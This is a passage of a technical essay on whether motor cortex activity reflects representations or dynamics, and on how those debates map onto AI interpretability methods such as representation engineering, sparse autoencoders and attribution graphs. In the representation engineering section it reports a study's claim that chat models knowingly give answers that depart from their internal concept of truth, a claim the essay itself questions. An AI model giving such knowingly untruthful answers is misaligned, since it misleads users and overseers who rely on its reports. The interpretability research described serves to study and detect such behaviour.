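However, a firing order common to all reaches can produce the same result. In the velocity model with delays, each neuron responds to a reach with its own bump of activity, scaled by a cosine of the target's direction. Three patterns across conditions (a constant, a cosine and a sine) can produce all the scalings, while the neurons' many different delays require many patterns across time. That model would therefore also be simplest across conditions, so the test supports a shared rule only over tuning models without delays.

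Ekaterina Kuzmina, Dmitrii Kriukov and Lebedev developed the sequence argument further in 2024, in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*. Part of their explanation is that principal component analysis can make a wave look like a rotation. Suppose three neurons fire in order, with neighbours' activity positively correlated and neurons 1 and 3 uncorrelated. The first two components then weight the neurons by (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) and (0.71, 0, −0.71). As activity passes from neuron 1 to neuron 3, the projected state moves in an arc from (0.5, 0.71) through (0.71, 0) to (0.5, −0.71), even though each neuron fires only once.

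Kuzmina and colleagues examined 59 recordings from five data sets and found a travelling wave in all five data sets. They also proposed a measure of rotation, the gyration number, that needs neither jPCA nor a reduction to a few dimensions. They compute it from a matrix that relates each neuron's rate of change to every neuron's firing rate. The imaginary part of the matrix's leading eigenvalues measures turning, and the real part measures growth or decay. Most reaching recordings scored high on turning, but some grasping data and two of three shuffled versions of the 2012 data did not.

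A wave makes the state rotate within one condition, but Kuzmina and colleagues found that it doesn't guarantee that different conditions rotate together. They do so only if the wave's average strength varies more between conditions than the individual neurons' strengths vary within each one. Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that we can infer a wave from rotations, but nothing about the system that generates it. That is a fair limit on what a plot can prove, but a wave describes the order in which neurons fire, and a dynamical rule is one possible cause of that order.

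### Feedback from the moving arm

A rule can also operate partly through the body. When an arm moves to a target and stops, its velocity changes before its position does, so the two trace a loop when plotted against each other, as they do for a pendulum. Signals from the arm could carry this rotation into the brain.

Kalidindi and colleagues trained an artificial network to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network had two layers of 500 units and received joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a 50 ms delay. In a posture task, a load pushed the arm about 3 cm and the network had to bring it back. In a reaching task, the network moved the arm to a target. The researchers also trained a version without recurrent connections, whose activity could change only when its inputs did, and analysed recordings from monkeys in similar tasks. The table gives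 R², the share of the variation in dx/dt that a fitted rule explains. The first figure in each cell is for a purely rotational rule, and the second is for any linear rule.

| Signal | Posture task | Reaching task |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 / 0.50 | – |
| Monkeys' somatosensory areas (with parietal cortex in the posture task) | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Monkeys' joint motion | 0.38–0.54 / 0.45–0.64 | 0.39 / 0.51 |
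| Monkeys' muscle activity | 0.02–0.09 / 0.07–0.19 | – |
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.83 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.46 / 0.56 |

Rotational dynamics fit joint motion and activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and limb position, about as well as they fit activity in the motor cortex. Removing the network's recurrent connections weakens its rotations but doesn't eliminate them. In a third task, the network followed a target that moved at constant speed, which broke the usual relation between position and velocity. The rotational fit fell to 0.13 with or without recurrent connections.

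So rotations in the motor cortex don't prove that the motor cortex generates them. But that doesn't mean feedback from the arm produced the rotations reported in 2012. Complex activity begins 100 to 150 ms before a reach, when there is no movement to sense, and Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture this early activity. The 200 ms window used in the 2012 study also largely avoids sensory feedback, which is why Michaels and colleagues used the same window. Signals from other brain areas could still be the source, because they can arrive before the arm moves.

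*Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) reports, however, that rotations in the motor cortex were weak or absent during grasping, and that no other linear rule fitted well either. Monkeys kept their arms still while a robot brought objects to their hands, in 35 combinations of object and orientation. The analysis covered only the movement before the hand touched the object.

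These methods might have missed a more complicated rule, so Suresh and colleagues also used LFADS, a recurrent network that learns a possibly nonlinear rule from recordings and uses it to clean up noisy firing rates. The cleaning helps only if the population follows some rule. For reaching, it raised a movement decoder's accuracy from an R² of 0.57 to 0.93, but for grasping it made little difference. Trajectory tangling showed a similar contrast. During reaching, neural activity was much less tangled than the motion of the arm, but during grasping it was at least as tangled as the motion of the hand and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex.

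These results count against the idea that the motor cortex always works as an autonomous pattern generator, but grasping may still follow a rule. Suresh and colleagues suggest that inputs may disturb the motor cortex more during grasping, and they can't exclude a rule in more dimensions than their samples of neurons could reveal. Finger movements that resemble reaches do produce rotations, so using the hand doesn't by itself explain the grasping results. Analysis choices also matter, because whether rotations appeared in the somatosensory cortex depended on whether Kuzmina and colleagues used a smoothing width of 10 or 20 ms for the grasping data.

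### Running the sequence backwards

All of this evidence comes from watching activity the animals produced naturally. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues instead asked monkeys to produce activity in an unnatural order. They used a brain-computer interface that turned activity in the motor cortex directly into cursor movement. If the network of neurons shapes the order of activity, monkeys should find that order hard to change.

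fmread's *Dynamical Constraints on Neural Population Activity*, an unsigned summary of the experiment, describes the design. Electrodes recorded about 90 neural units, and the researchers reduced their activity to a state with ten dimensions. They then used two mappings from this state to the cursor's position on a flat screen. One followed the movement that the monkey intended. The other showed the state from an angle that kept the neural paths apart, so that the monkey could see the course its own activity was taking.

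With the second kind of view, the researchers could ask the monkeys to produce a natural path in reverse. In one task, the monkey had to steer the cursor through an intermediate target against the natural direction. The cursor followed its usual course before hooking back towards the target. In another task, gradually narrowing boundaries on the screen marked the required path. The cursor kept to its natural course even when this made the monkey fail. Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity* notes that the monkeys had visual feedback and the incentive of a reward. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) reports that the monkeys also failed to depart sideways from the natural sequences, even after extended practice.

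The design is strong because a reversed path consists of states the population has already visited. The monkeys' difficulty must therefore lie in the order of the patterns, since their neurons can produce each one. In the two-neuron example, the rule takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), but a reversal would require it to take (0, 1) to (1, 0), which it doesn't do. On a purely representational account, nothing about the states themselves prevents the reversal. A defender of tuning would have to add that the monkeys couldn't go through the corresponding intentions in reverse, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

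The source of the constraint is still unknown. It could lie in connections within the motor cortex, in loops through other areas, or in inputs that the monkeys couldn't control. The experiment also doesn't show what longer training might achieve. In Pecchia's account, Byron Yu, one of the researchers, describes the sequences as obligatory "on a one-to-two-hour timescale". Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, likewise concludes only that the dynamics can't change rapidly.

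Other brain-computer interface studies show how far a fixed rule can explain neural activity. Athalye and Khanna report that animals used the same neural dynamics to control an interface across different movements. In their model, such dynamics reduce the input the population needs, though feedback still helps steer it. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, studied people who moved a cursor for anywhere from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. Short and long movements in the same direction began from the same neural state, as Yin (2025) had reported in a preprint, but activity was sustained during long movements, as if the dynamics had paused. Under a complete autonomous rule, the same starting state could not lead to both patterns, so either an input held the activity in place or the recordings missed a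 difference between the starting states.

### Networks with both tuning and dynamics

A dynamical system can produce the tuning that earlier physiologists found. Michaels and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 200 units to generate the hand velocities for reaches in 13 directions, without giving any unit a preferred direction. After training, velocity tuning explained on average 63 percent of the variation in a unit's activity, much as in real neurons, and population vectors traced the reaches. But the units' preferred directions changed rapidly once the movement began. The network's activity also rotated and passed the covariance-matched test.

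This explains how the population vector could work so well for decades even if the motor cortex is a dynamical system. It doesn't make representation an illusion. The network was trained so that its output, a weighted sum of its units' activity, equaled hand velocity. The population as a whole therefore carried velocity in a form that the output used, which meets the functional criterion of Pohl and colleagues even though no single unit had a stable meaning.

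Another approach builds tuning and dynamics into one model from the start. Musacchio (2025), in *Shared dynamics, diverse responses*, explains a study by Genkin and colleagues of monkeys that judged which of two colours dominated a checkerboard. The model has a decision variable x that nobody observes directly and that changes over the course of each trial. Every neuron is tuned to x in its own way. In general form,

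dx/dt = F(x) + input and rᵢ = fᵢ(x)

where F is the rule of change and fᵢ the tuning curve of neuron i. Suppose x drifts from 0 to 1 during a decision. A neuron whose rate increases with x will fire more and more, and one that prefers x = 0.5 will fire most halfway through. Their time courses look unrelated, but one rule drives both. Here tuning describes what the neurons carry information about, and the dynamics describe how that quantity changes. The tuning accounts of the motor cortex used variables that an experimenter could measure from outside, such as hand velocity, whereas x has to be inferred from the neurons themselves.

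### Null models, new conditions and perturbations

The dispute has raised the standard for claims about dynamics. A researcher who finds rotations now has to compare them with data that share the simpler features of the recording, and has to record enough neurons and conditions for the comparison to be meaningful. In the monkey data that Michaels and colleagues tested, the result generally became significant only with more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions. A statistically significant effect can also be small, as in Kalidindi and colleagues' tracking task, where the rotational fit was 0.13.

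Predicting conditions left out of the fitting is a harder test, but it can also mislead. Lebedev and colleagues used linear regression to turn the 2012 recordings into a circle, and then into a figure of eight. They fitted the regression on half of the reaches and it worked on the other half, though nobody thinks the motor cortex computes a figure of eight. It worked because the target was the same function of time for every reach, so the regression needed only the activity that all reaches share. A prediction is better evidence for a rule if it concerns what differs between conditions, such as how activity will develop from a new starting state.

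Even an accurate model of the differences may have the wrong mechanism if it is fitted to a small sample of neurons. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) built two artificial networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, in which a line of stable states holds the running total. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and no pattern sustains itself. They recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear dynamical model to each recording.

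Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had the structure of a line attractor, although the chain was not one. In a linear network, an activity pattern with a real eigenvalue λ fades with a time constant of τ/|1 − λ|, where τ is the time constant of a single neuron. Every λ in the chain is 0, so each pattern fades within about τ, and the memory lasts only because the signal passes through many steps. A model with a few units has no room for so many steps, so it can match the long memory only by moving one λ close to 1, as in a line attractor. At λ = 0.99, the time constant is 100τ. In nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues found that partial recordings could also lead to models with false stable states and false limit cycles, which are closed loops that the state settles into.

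More recordings of the same kind wouldn't necessarily expose the error, so Qian and colleagues call for experiments that disturb the activity directly. In the line attractor they built, a disturbance along the line would change the stored total and the change would persist, whereas in their feedforward chain the effect would travel down the remaining steps and disappear.

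## Circuits against population spaces, and how the disputes translate to AI

The motor cortex dispute is about whether neural activity stands for something or follows a rule. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to explain cognition by particular neurons and their connections or by the activity of whole populations. The two disputes are separate, but they are easy to confuse because tuning accounts mostly described single neurons and dynamical accounts described populations.

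In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as attractors. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) explains recall in such a network as a trajectory, in which a partial or corrupted cue sets the starting state and the state then moves to a stored pattern. Take four neurons whose activity is either +1 or −1, and let the stored pattern be ξ = (+1, +1, −1, −1). The connection between neurons i and j is

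wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ

so neurons that agree in the pattern pull each other towards the same value, and the rest pull each other towards opposite values. Each neuron takes the sign of its total input. If the cue is (−1, +1, −1, −1), neuron 1 is wrong. Its input is (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, so it switches to +1, and the other three keep their values. A cue with three errors, (−1, −1, +1, −1), goes instead to (−1, −1, +1, +1), the mirror image of the pattern, which is also an attractor.

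The final state represents the stored pattern, it is an attractor, and six connections produce it. All three descriptions are true, and the disputes are about which one explains why the network recovers the pattern. Different wiring can produce the same attractor. Cutting the connection between neurons 1 and 2 lowers neuron 1's input for the first cue from 3 to 2, but the network still recovers the pattern.

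### Barack and Krakauer's two views

In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named the two sides of the dispute over wiring. The physiologist Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by the connections between neurons, and the Sherringtonian view explains cognition in the same way. On this view, nodes transform signals and pass them along specific connections. On the Hopfieldian view, populations of neurons implement representational spaces, and cognition is movement within these spaces or transformation from one to another.

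Barack and Krakauer illustrate the difference with a task in which a monkey watches a field of dots, most of them moving at random, and reports with its eyes which way the rest are going. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons in a visual area called MT signal motion in their preferred directions, and neurons in the parietal cortex add up these signals until they reach a threshold that triggers the choice. However, many individual parietal neurons don't show this adding up, which becomes evident only when researchers combine the neurons' activity. On the Hopfieldian account, the decision is a movement through a space with one axis for the evidence and another for the choice.

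Both views accept that single neurons and populations matter, but they differ over what comes first in an explanation. Barack and Krakauer distinguish first-level explainers from second-level ones, which explain the first-level ones. When a fast ball breaks a brittle window, the ball's speed is a first-level explainer, and the throw is a second-level explainer because it explains the speed. In their account of cognition, the properties of population spaces are first-level explainers and the wiring is second-level.

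In their main example, monkeys had to remember two images in order, and population activity in the prefrontal cortex had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. To see why dimensions could matter, suppose two neurons have activities a and b, each 0 or 1, and a third neuron must detect when exactly one of them is active. It can't do this by comparing a weighted sum of a and b with a threshold, because no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Now add a neuron that fires only when both are active, with activity c = ab. The sum a + b − 2c is 1 when exactly one of the first two is active, and 0 otherwise. Neurons that respond to combinations add dimensions, which make more distinctions easy to read out.

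Barack and Krakauer argue that the Sherringtonian view can't offer this explanation, because dimensionality is a property of the population. That seems too strong. In the small example, the extra dimension exists because one identifiable neuron has particular inputs, and a circuit diagram would show them. Their argument is stronger when many different wirings would produce the same dimensionality, since the details of any one wiring would then add little to the explanation.

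### What counts as a representation

Poldrack (2020) notes in *The physics of representation* that neuroscientists use the word "representation" broadly and without controversy, while philosophers of mind dispute it. Barack and Krakauer want a narrower meaning than the usual one of an informative signal that guides behaviour. On their account, a representation must have content (be about something), be evaluable (for example, as true or accurate) and be detachable (able to occur without its typical cause). It must also combine systematically with other representations, and the system must produce and use it.

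Detachability is the hardest of these to show. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, respond to pictures of airplanes, but Barack and Krakauer think this alone doesn't establish a representation of airplanes. Better evidence would be the same activity in someone who is planning a trip or telling a story about last summer's holiday.

Their view combines representation and dynamics. Representations are regions of a state space, such as basins of attraction (the sets of states that lead to a given attractor), and computation is movement within and between spaces. But not all such movement is representational. In reaching movements, they count preparatory neural activity as a representation of the plan because it recurs in different sensory contexts, helps control the movement and can be in error. They say the rotations in neural activity that follow carry out the plan without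 representing it.

The philosopher Luis Favela uses the same reaching experiments to argue that dynamical explanations can do without representations. He distinguishes the claim that researchers can understand neural systems as dynamical systems from the stronger claim that neural systems are dynamical systems. His precedent is the nerve impulse, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled in 1952 with four differential equations. A later simplification, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, needs only two:

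dV/dt = V − V³/3 − W + I

dW/dt = 0.08(V + 0.7 − 0.8W)

Here V is the cell's voltage, W is a slower recovery process and I is the current entering the cell. With enough current, V rises sharply, W follows, and W then pulls V back down. This explanation doesn't require V to represent anything. Favela argues that motor control can work similarly, with the nervous system generating patterns that drive the muscles rather than encode the movement.

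The nerve impulse is an easy case because few people would expect it to have content. Reaching is harder because the preparatory state differs from reach to reach and helps determine what follows. Barack and Krakauer call that state a plan, but a dynamical theorist can call it an initial condition without changing the equations. Evidence that the state occurs when an animal only considers reaching would favour calling it a plan. Favela concludes that representations aren't always necessary in neuroscience, but he doesn't propose to eliminate them. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao likewise accepts loose uses of "representation" and objects only to equivocating between them and mental representation.

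Favela therefore agrees with Barack and Krakauer about populations but disagrees with them about representations. Accounts based on single neurons or circuits can also include representations or omit them. Classic tuning studies assigned content to single neurons. The half-centre model, a circuit in which neurons driving opposing muscles inhibit one another, explains movement by its wiring, without assigning content to the neurons.

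### Manifolds and the wiring behind them

*A neural manifold view of the brain* (Perich, Narain and Gallego, 2025) makes the manifold its central concept. It defines a manifold as the possible collective states of a population of neurons, given the constraints imposed by their connections and the animal's behaviour. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* adds that the manifold must be a smooth surface, and that its low dimension is a property of the surface itself. For example, a bowl takes up three dimensions, but two numbers specify any point on it.

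In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 234 Juan Gallego* (2026), Gallego says a 2014 experiment convinced him that manifolds are more than a convenient way to plot data. Monkeys moved a cursor with activity in their motor cortex, and the experimenters then changed how that activity controlled the cursor. The monkeys learned the new mapping easily if they could use their neurons' existing patterns of joint activity, but not if they had to produce new ones. For example, suppose the activities of two neurons, x1 and x2, always rise and fall together along the line x1 = x2. A cursor that responds to x1 + x2 is then easy to control, but moving one that responds to x1 − x2 requires activity off that line.

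Gallego concludes that manifolds are as real as chairs and tables and have causal power. The experiment is good evidence that the constraint is real, but weaker evidence that the manifold is the cause, because the manifold may only summarise what the connections allow. Tatiana Engel, a computational neuroscientist, also cautions in Brain Inspired's *BI 226 Tatiana Engel* that one can always find a low-dimensional projection with some lawful structure in very high-dimensional activity, but that it gives a very reduced picture of the circuit. A manifold also leaves out the order of states. The state could travel round a ring in either direction, or stay still, without changing the ring.

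Barack, Krakauer and Engel spoke at a workshop on the two views in August 2023. Its programme, CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), lists what the Hopfieldian view had yet to incorporate: the different functions of cell types, the origin and benefits of tuning curves, and the mechanisms that produce representational spaces. The organisers left open whether the views should merge, the Hopfieldian view should absorb the Sherringtonian one, or both should remain.

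Work on the fruit fly's sense of direction shows how the last of these objections could be answered. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes neurons arranged in a circle in the fly's brain, with a single bump of activity that moves round the circle as the fly turns. Theorists predicted that such a system would need cells to push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise, and more than twenty years later researchers found those cells and mapped their lopsided connections. When experimenters used light to create a second bump, the original one disappeared, as expected from the inhibition in the model.

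Mice also have a ring manifold for head direction, but their neurons aren't laid out in a ring, and researchers haven't found the strong mutual excitation that the classic model uses. Other models produce the same ring through inhibition. As in the four-neuron network, the states alone don't reveal the wiring. Langdon and colleagues therefore consider a manifold on its own only a description of the computation.

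Where neurons respond to mixtures of variables, they suggest looking for a circuit between patterns of activity instead of between single neurons. The simplest version is

dx/dt = −x + m(n · x)

where m and n are patterns across the whole population. The network measures how strongly n is present in its state x and adds m in proportion. If k = n · x is that strength, then taking the dot product of both sides with n gives dk/dt = (n · m − 1)k. When n · m is 1, k stays constant and the network has a memory. When it is smaller, k fades. This is a circuit, since it says what drives what, but its parts are population patterns.

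*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes a different reconciliation. Local connections can form widely distributed routes, because a signal may take many multi-step paths. The connections alone show which routes a network can use, but finding which ones it uses for a particular input requires looking at its activity.

### How AI researchers took up the labels

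Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) brought the two views into AI research in *Representation Engineering*. They describe mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into circuits, as Sherringtonian. Their own approach, which they present as a counterpart to the Hopfieldian view, treats representations as the unit of analysis and aims to read and control them.

To detect a concept such as truthfulness in a model's internal vectors, researchers give the model prompts that ask how truthful a statement is and record the vector at the last token. They subtract one vector from the other for pairs of prompts and apply principal component analysis to the differences. The first component is the reading vector v, and the dot product h · v scores any new internal vector h for truthfulness. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

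To control the model, they change h. Adding v strengthens the concept, subtracting it weakens it, and a projection removes it:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²)v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), adding v gives (4, 4) and removing it gives (0, 4).

Zou and colleagues tested three chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The answers the models rated most probable were right 32 percent of the time on average, while those chosen by the reading vector were right 57 to 61 percent of the time. They conclude that the models often knowingly give answers that depart from their internal concept of truth. But information that the models never use would produce the same gap. Their control experiments provide better evidence of use, because changing the models' internal activity to make them more honest improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. Neither result tests detachability,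 because the prompts name the concept and contain the statement to be judged.

Representation engineering contains little of the dynamics that Barack and Krakauer describe. It gives a direction at each layer, but no rule for how one state leads to the next. Dynamics do matter when Zou and colleagues change several layers at once, because changes in early layers carry through to later ones and can weaken the effect of vectors computed in advance. They therefore recompute the vectors layer by layer. They also distinguish the Hopfieldian view from Hopfield networks, in which movement towards an attractor is central. Representation engineering largely leaves out such movement.

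*Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) comes closer in its language, treating a model's written, step-by-step reasoning as movement between representation spaces. But each space is a single principal component at one layer, and knowing that activity moved from one space to another doesn't explain what caused the move.

Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits can't fully explain these models, even in principle, because models often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This doesn't follow. The four-neuron network is purely a circuit, and it still works after losing a connection because other connections do the same job. Such robustness makes circuits harder to find, since removing one part may have no visible effect, but it doesn't show that they are absent.

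Another reason the labels fit AI research badly is that its circuits often connect features instead of neurons, and a feature is usually a pattern across many neurons. Like the circuit between patterns m and n, such a circuit has Sherringtonian connections between Hopfieldian parts. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares the move from neurons to features with neuroscience's move from single neurons to populations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists methods for finding sparse representations, the kind that sparse autoencoders are used to find, under the Hopfieldian heading.

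Dynamical neuroscientists, by contrast, set wiring aside, partly because it is very hard to measure both the connections and the activity of the same neurons in a behaving animal. Transformers don't have this problem, since researchers can read every weight, but the argument that wiring is the wrong level of explanation could still apply.

### Four units of analysis

The table sets out what researchers assume when they choose each unit, and what evidence would count against a claim that uses it.

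| Unit | Takes as given | Explains | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature or direction | A concept has a stable direction in activation space | What information a state carries and, if interventions work, what later processing uses | The direction stops tracking the concept in new contexts, or changing it has no effect on behaviour that supposedly depends on it |
| Manifold | The sampled conditions reveal the states the system can reach | Which combinations of activity are easy to produce, and how a variable such as heading is laid out | The system readily produces states off the surface under the same constraints |
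| Trajectory | An order of steps, and a state that includes everything relevant | Why one state follows another, and what happens after a disturbance | The same state and input lead to different continuations, or the fitted rule fails from new starting states |
| Circuit | A division of the network into parts | Which parts and connections produce a behaviour | Disabling the proposed connections leaves the behaviour intact and no backup accounts for it |

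An explanation based on features can fail where one based on circuits still works. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the possibility that a network represents something tacitly, without any explicit representation of it. The four-neuron network behaves as if it followed a rule that neurons 1 and 2 should agree, but no activity represents that rule, which exists only in the connections. This resembles Favela's position, except that the explanation here is based on the network's wiring.

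Trajectories don't automatically replace features. Fernando and Guitchounts took their approach from neural population dynamics, partly because sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train for every new model and their features aren't always clear or causally effective. Those are good reasons to try another method, but the states along a trajectory could still represent something.

"Features against trajectories and circuits" therefore combines two separate choices. The first is whether to study what a state represents or how it becomes the next one, and trajectories and circuits are grouped together here because both describe change. The second is whether an explanation must name parts and connections. Features and trajectories are grouped together on this choice, since both can describe a population without specifying how its units connect. A circuit made of features depends on both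 choices. If an intervention shows that one of its features does nothing, the circuit loses a part, but a rule fitted to the whole state may still predict what the model does next.

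## The case for features and directions

Researchers who explain a model by its features hold that its state is a sum of meaningful parts. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, write the idea as

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

where h is the state, each w is the fixed direction of one feature, and each x is that feature's strength, which is zero or positive. Only a few of the n strengths are above zero at any one time. While a model reads about Paris, for instance, its state might be the sum of a direction for France, one for capital cities and one for proper nouns.

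If this is right, naming the parts also helps to explain the computation. Apart from a rescaling step, every layer begins by taking weighted sums of the state's entries. If r is the list of weights for one such sum, then

r · h ≈ x₁(r · w₁) + x₂(r · w₂) + … + xₙ(r · wₙ)

so the layer's input splits into one contribution per feature. A feature with strength 2 and r · w = 0.5 contributes 1, whatever else is in the state. That is the main reason for expecting that one could write the whole computation as interactions between features.

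The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions. Anthropic's interpretability team argued in 2024, in its Transformer Circuits Thread, that whether every concept has a single line to itself matters less than whether features behave linearly, so that combining two concepts adds their vectors. The day of the week, for example, might need a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and most existing methods could handle that. The team wrote that if features did not behave linearly at all, it would be "back to the drawing board".

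### Three features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. That limit is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which works because few features are active at once.

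Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to illustrate how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A network with two dimensions that must store red, green and blue can give red the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. One can then read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the state with the feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero (the ReLU function).

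| Active at strength 1 | State | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the readout recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and three cancel out. Different colors can also produce the same state. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give the state (1/3, 0). If at most two features are ever active at once, the pink can't occur, so the state can only represent the dark red.

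With more directions, some overlaps become positive and produce false readings. If five features are spread evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only feature 1 is active, it reads 1 and each of its neighbours reads 0.31. Subtracting 0.35 from every reading before the ReLU removes these false readings. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, they read only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. After the subtraction and the ReLU, only feature 2 has a positive reading, even though it is inactive.

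In 2022 researchers at Anthropic trained small networks of this kind, with the form ReLU(WᵀWx + b), to reproduce their input x. The columns of W are the feature directions, and b holds the amounts to add or subtract. When few enough features were active, some of the networks learned evenly spread directions and small negative values of b. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when each feature is either on or off, such a scheme with suitable directions can recover every combination of up to roughly √d active features, and almost all combinations of up to roughly d/log n. For d = 4,096, √d is 64, though the exact limit depends on constants. Overlaps can also be much smaller in that many dimensions, about 1/64 compared with 1/2 for the triangle.

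The mathematics shows that superposition is possible and useful, but not that language models use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for large models. The usual evidence is that many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so two neurons can represent them without superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clean examples of both superposition and single-purpose neurons in real language models, so neither description has to fit a whole network.

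### Training a sparse autoencoder

If a state is a sum of a few features from a long list, one can try to learn the list from many recorded states. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual form of the first, which turns a state h into feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

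The second step rebuilds the state as ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre, where each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. There are usually several times as many features as entries in h. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its states at one layer, and adjust the matrices and offsets to reduce

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink this penalty by making the columns long and the strengths tiny.

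In the colour example above, the strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and (1, 2/3, 2/3) rebuild the same state perfectly, but the penalty on strengths is λ/3 for the first and 7λ/3 for the second, so training favours the first, dark red. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9. Some later designs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

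After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the passages in which it is strongest. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, the method worked on models with billions of parameters. They also list its failures. A feature found with one random starting point may not appear with another. A feature in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one, and a specific feature may absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature is inactive in some cases its label covers.

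A deeper reason for caution is that no term in L depends on what the model does next. An autoencoder could find a tidy description of the state made of directions that no later layer uses. By the standard of Pohl and colleagues, its features are sensitive to something, but training does not establish whether they are functional.

### From a list to a circuit

Even a perfect dictionary of features would seem to leave a network unexplained, just as a parts list for an engine doesn't explain how the engine runs. This objection is serious by the field's own standards. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the aim as understanding networks through causal explanations, and a list of active features doesn't identify causes.

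Proponents of features reply with the attribution graph, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of computation as well as a state. The researchers then ran the model on one prompt and used the features active at each token and layer as the nodes of the graph.

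Attention and normalisation are nonlinear, so to calculate the edges, one holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at the values they had on this prompt. Each feature then contributes linearly to the inputs of later ones. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is the source's strength times the amount each unit of that strength adds to the target's input.

A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might have a "Texas" feature with strength 1.5, which adds 0.8 per unit to the input of an "Austin" feature, and a "capital city" feature with strength 1, which adds 0.6 per unit. The edges into "Austin" are then 1.2 and 0.6, and with an offset of −0.5 its input is 1.3. According to the graph, removing "Texas" would lower that input to 0.1, which an experimenter can test by switching the feature off in the real model. Researchers drop the weakest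 edges, follow the strong ones from the prompt to the answer, and test the resulting explanation in this way.

This answers the objection that features explain nothing, because the graph shows what causes what, but only for one prompt at a time. Arora and colleagues note that both the nodes and the edges can change with the input. A linear rule fitted near one fixed point of a nonlinear network has the same limit, since it can be accurate there and wrong elsewhere. A general explanation would require evidence that the same features play the same role across many prompts. Fixing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why the model moved information from some positions and not others, which may be what needs explaining.

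### Adding a direction to a state

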